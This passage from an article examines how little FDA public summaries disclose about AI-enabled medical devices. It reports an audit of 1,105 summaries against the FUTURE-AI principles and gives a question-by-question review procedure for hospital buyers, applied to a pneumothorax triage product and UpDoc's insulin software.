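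Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small clinic may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Either can save copies of the existing attributes before 28 December. A vendor that followed the rule will still have the document after that date, so it would have little reason to call the request burdensome.

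### An audit of 1,105 FDA summaries

In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (August 2026), Salih, Díaz and colleagues audited how much the FDA's public summaries reveal about AI-enabled devices. They used a program to search 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for keywords such as "bias", "robustness" and "repeatability". Seven researchers then judged whether each mention came with real evidence, and discussed doubtful cases at weekly meetings. They also read summaries without any keywords to check whether the search had missed relevant evidence.

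The researchers scored each summary yes or no on the six principles of FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare. They excluded 586 of the 1,105 summaries because they contained no relevant evidence, and calculated their percentages from the other 519. The last column below includes the excluded summaries and counts them as "no".

| Principle | Examples of evidence that counted | Summaries | Share of 519 | Share of 1,105 |
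|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Stress tests, repeat tests, varied image acquisition | 299 | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality | Tests at several institutions or on external data | 174 | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | Usability tests, clinicians' feedback, fit with clinical work | 136 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | Results by subgroup, measures against bias | 130 | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability | Origin of data and model, logs, continuous evaluation | 43 | 8.3% | 3.9% |
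| Explainability | Heat maps, highlighted regions | 18 | 3.5% | 1.6% |

No summary had evidence for all six principles, and only three had evidence for five. Of the 519 summaries, 128 (24.7%) had evidence for none. It isn't clear how these 128 differ from the 586 that the researchers excluded, apparently for the same reason. If both groups are counted, about 65% of the 1,105 summaries had no evidence for any principle, far more than the published "nearly one quarter".

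The results on data are poor by either count. A hospital usually can't learn from the summary whether a company tested its device at more than one institution, or how the device performed in different groups of patients. The categories are also lenient enough that a summary could score on fairness with a single comparison of men and women, even if it gave no ages and no details of the X-ray units.

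Robustness, the principle closest to repeatability, scored highest, at 57.6%. Much of the evidence concerned repeat tests, but a summary could also score by describing how the device handles missing data, so the share of summaries that report a repeat test is probably lower.

Even the 8.3% figure overstates traceability, because some summaries earned credit for mentioning a traceability matrix, a standard software document that links each requirement to a test. Such a matrix helps an auditor check the code, but a hospital can't learn from it where the training images came from.

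Disclosure improved on some points and worsened on others. The share of summaries with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, while the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. Salih and colleagues found no clear link between the year of clearance and the chance that a summary covered at least three principles (odds ratio 1.02, 95% interval 0.88 to 1.19), and no clear difference between radiology devices and others.

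The low score for explainability matters less for the pneumothorax product. The researchers counted highlighted image regions as evidence of explainability, but the US triage rule doesn't allow this type of software to direct the radiologist to a location in the image. A triage product can score poorly on explainability because it follows the law. More generally, the FDA doesn't require companies to follow FUTURE-AI, and Karim Lekadir, one of the auditors, was also the guideline's lead author. The counts are still useful to readers who don't accept all six principles as the right standard.

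In an earlier review, Muralidharan and colleagues looked more directly at patient demographics, examining 692 FDA-authorised devices in 2024. Salih and colleagues report that only 3.6% of the validation data sets included patients' race or ethnicity, while 81.6% of the reports omitted age and 99.1% omitted socioeconomic information. The missing ages are the most troubling for a buyer of X-ray software, because age is easy to record and, unlike race, appears in nearly every hospital's image files.

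### What a gap in a public summary proves

The main objection to such audits is that a company may have done a test and described it only in its confidential file. Salih and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating missing evidence as proof that a company didn't comply. FDA reviewers can ask for information that never reaches the summary. A researcher should therefore write "not disclosed" rather than "not tested".

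The more often companies report a test they have done, the more strongly its absence from a summary suggests that the company didn't do it. Suppose 70 of 100 companies tested repeatability and 42 of those 70 said so in their summaries. Of the 58 companies that didn't mention the test, 28 did it, so a company that doesn't mention it has a 48% chance of having done it, compared with 70% for all companies. If only 7 of the 70 had mentioned the test, 63 of the 93 other companies would have done it, or 68%, and a reader would learn almost nothing from its absence.

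By this reasoning, a summary that omits the origin of the training data is weak evidence against the product, because hardly any summaries include it. A summary that reports no test on outside data deserves more suspicion, since many competitors report one. The hospital can't rely on the unseen evidence in either case, because it can't check whether the patients in the confidential file resemble its own, and the FDA didn't assess the device for that hospital.

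Salih and colleagues propose that every public summary include a section on trustworthy AI with standard terms and minimum requirements. Readers could then learn much more from an omission, because it is hard to justify leaving a required field blank. The FDA's example model card could be a starting point, but only if the agency made some of the card's fields compulsory.

Researchers can also request government records, although this is slow. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit about a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In the first three months, the agency sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors without announcing it. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, rising to 84% after human clinical review. These were insurance tools, not medical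 devices. A request for a device file would probably produce less detail because the law protects trade secrets.

### A review procedure for buyers

A hospital can look for answers first in the public summary, then in the full instructions, and then by writing to the company. It should move to the last column of the table only if none of these provides an answer. The sufficient answers use the invented data for the pneumothorax software.

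| Topic | Question | A sufficient answer | If there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Do the stated patients, users and setting match ours? | Adults in emergency departments; radiologists; frontal X-rays | Don't use the device on patients or in departments that the statement leaves out |
| Intended use | Did a study measure the benefit in the brochure? | Time until a radiologist opened the X-ray, with and without the software | Ignore the claim when comparing products |
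| Data | Where did the test images come from? | Two academic and two community hospitals in four states, in 2025; none supplied training data | Test the software on the hospital's own archive before signing |
| Data | How many patients had the condition, overall and in important groups? | 240 with a pneumothorax, 14 of them over 85, with an interval for each result | Treat performance in those groups as unknown, and tell the radiologists |
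| Data | Who decided the correct answers? | Two radiologists who couldn't see the software's output, and a third for disagreements | Don't rank the product against a competitor by sensitivity |
| Repeated results | Does the same patient get the same result twice? | The number of repeated X-rays, and how many flags changed | Run the same files twice, then compare pairs of X-rays taken close together on different units |
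| Repeated results | Is the version on sale the version the company tested? | Matching version numbers, or a list of changes with new results | Don't sign until the company confirms the version in writing |

The hospital can make up for some missing answers by testing the software on its own archive. Such a test can show how the software performs on the hospital's own patients, even if the company never reveals where the original images came from. But no local test can make up for a mismatch in intended use. If the hospital wants emergency doctors to act on the flags at night and the company names only radiologists as users, the hospital should look for another product.

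A buyer can sometimes work out a missing number. Suppose a summary gives a total of 600 X-rays and a sensitivity of 92%, with a 95% interval of 87.4% to 95.0%, but not the number of patients with a pneumothorax. Half the width of the interval is 3.8 percentage points, so a rough estimate is:

number of cases ≈ 1.96² × 0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 0.038² ≈ 196

About a third of the test images therefore showed a pneumothorax, compared with 2% in the invented emergency department, so any predictive value in the brochure is probably much too high for everyday use. The estimate is less reliable when the interval is very wide or the study included several images from each patient.

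An individual clinician usually can't run a test or negotiate a contract, but can read the indications for use in a few minutes. If the software flags an X-ray of a 15-year-old and its indications cover only adults, the radiologist should disregard the flag and report the problem to whoever manages the software. Researchers can use the same seven questions to compare products, as long as two people score each summary separately and publish their scores.

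### The procedure applied to a real device

The FDA cleared UpDoc's insulin software in December 2025. It is a demanding test of the procedure, though not a triage product, because it combines a fixed dosing formula with a conversation that, according to the company, uses large language models. The table checks what the FDA has published about the software against the questions.

| Question | What the FDA has published | What a clinic should do |
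|---|---|---|
| Who is it for? | Adults with type 2 diabetes, on prescription; patients with type 1 diabetes should not use it | Check each patient's type of diabetes before prescribing |
| How does it work? | A clinician sets the dosing plan; a "Conversation Service" talks to the patient, with no mention of a language model | Ask which model it uses and who can change it |
| Did a study measure the benefit? | The decision summary lists no clinical study | Give no weight to claims of better glucose control until the company supplies a study |
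| How accurate is the conversation? | Satisfactory usability studies and software tests, but no error rate | Ask how often it recorded the wrong number, and with which patients |
| Does it give the same result twice? | The same inputs always produce the same dose | Check whether the same spoken number always produces the same input |
| What may change? | UpDoc may add languages and new ways to enter data | Ask for separate test results for each addition |

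A clinic can act on the answer about intended use, because a doctor can tell from it which patients qualify and which decisions remain with the clinician. The answers on data are much weaker. A clinic can't tell whether UpDoc measured how well its software handles older patients' speech, strong accents or a noisy kitchen, or whether FDA reviewers saw any such results.

The published answer on repeated results covers only the formula. A clinic could test the rest by having staff and volunteers read 300 blood glucose values aloud to the software. If it recorded every value correctly, the true error rate would probably be below 1%, assuming that errors occur independently. At a rate just under 1%, a patient who reported one value a day could still have three or four recorded wrongly in a year, and some errors could change an insulin dose.

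To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the clinic would need about 3,000 readings without an error. Few clinics could collect that many, but UpDoc could spread the work across all its customers. The clinic should therefore ask UpDoc for its measured error rate, the number of readings behind it and the languages it covers. If UpDoc won't provide them, the clinic should have patients confirm every number on the screen before the software calculates a dose, or choose a product in which patients type the number themselves.
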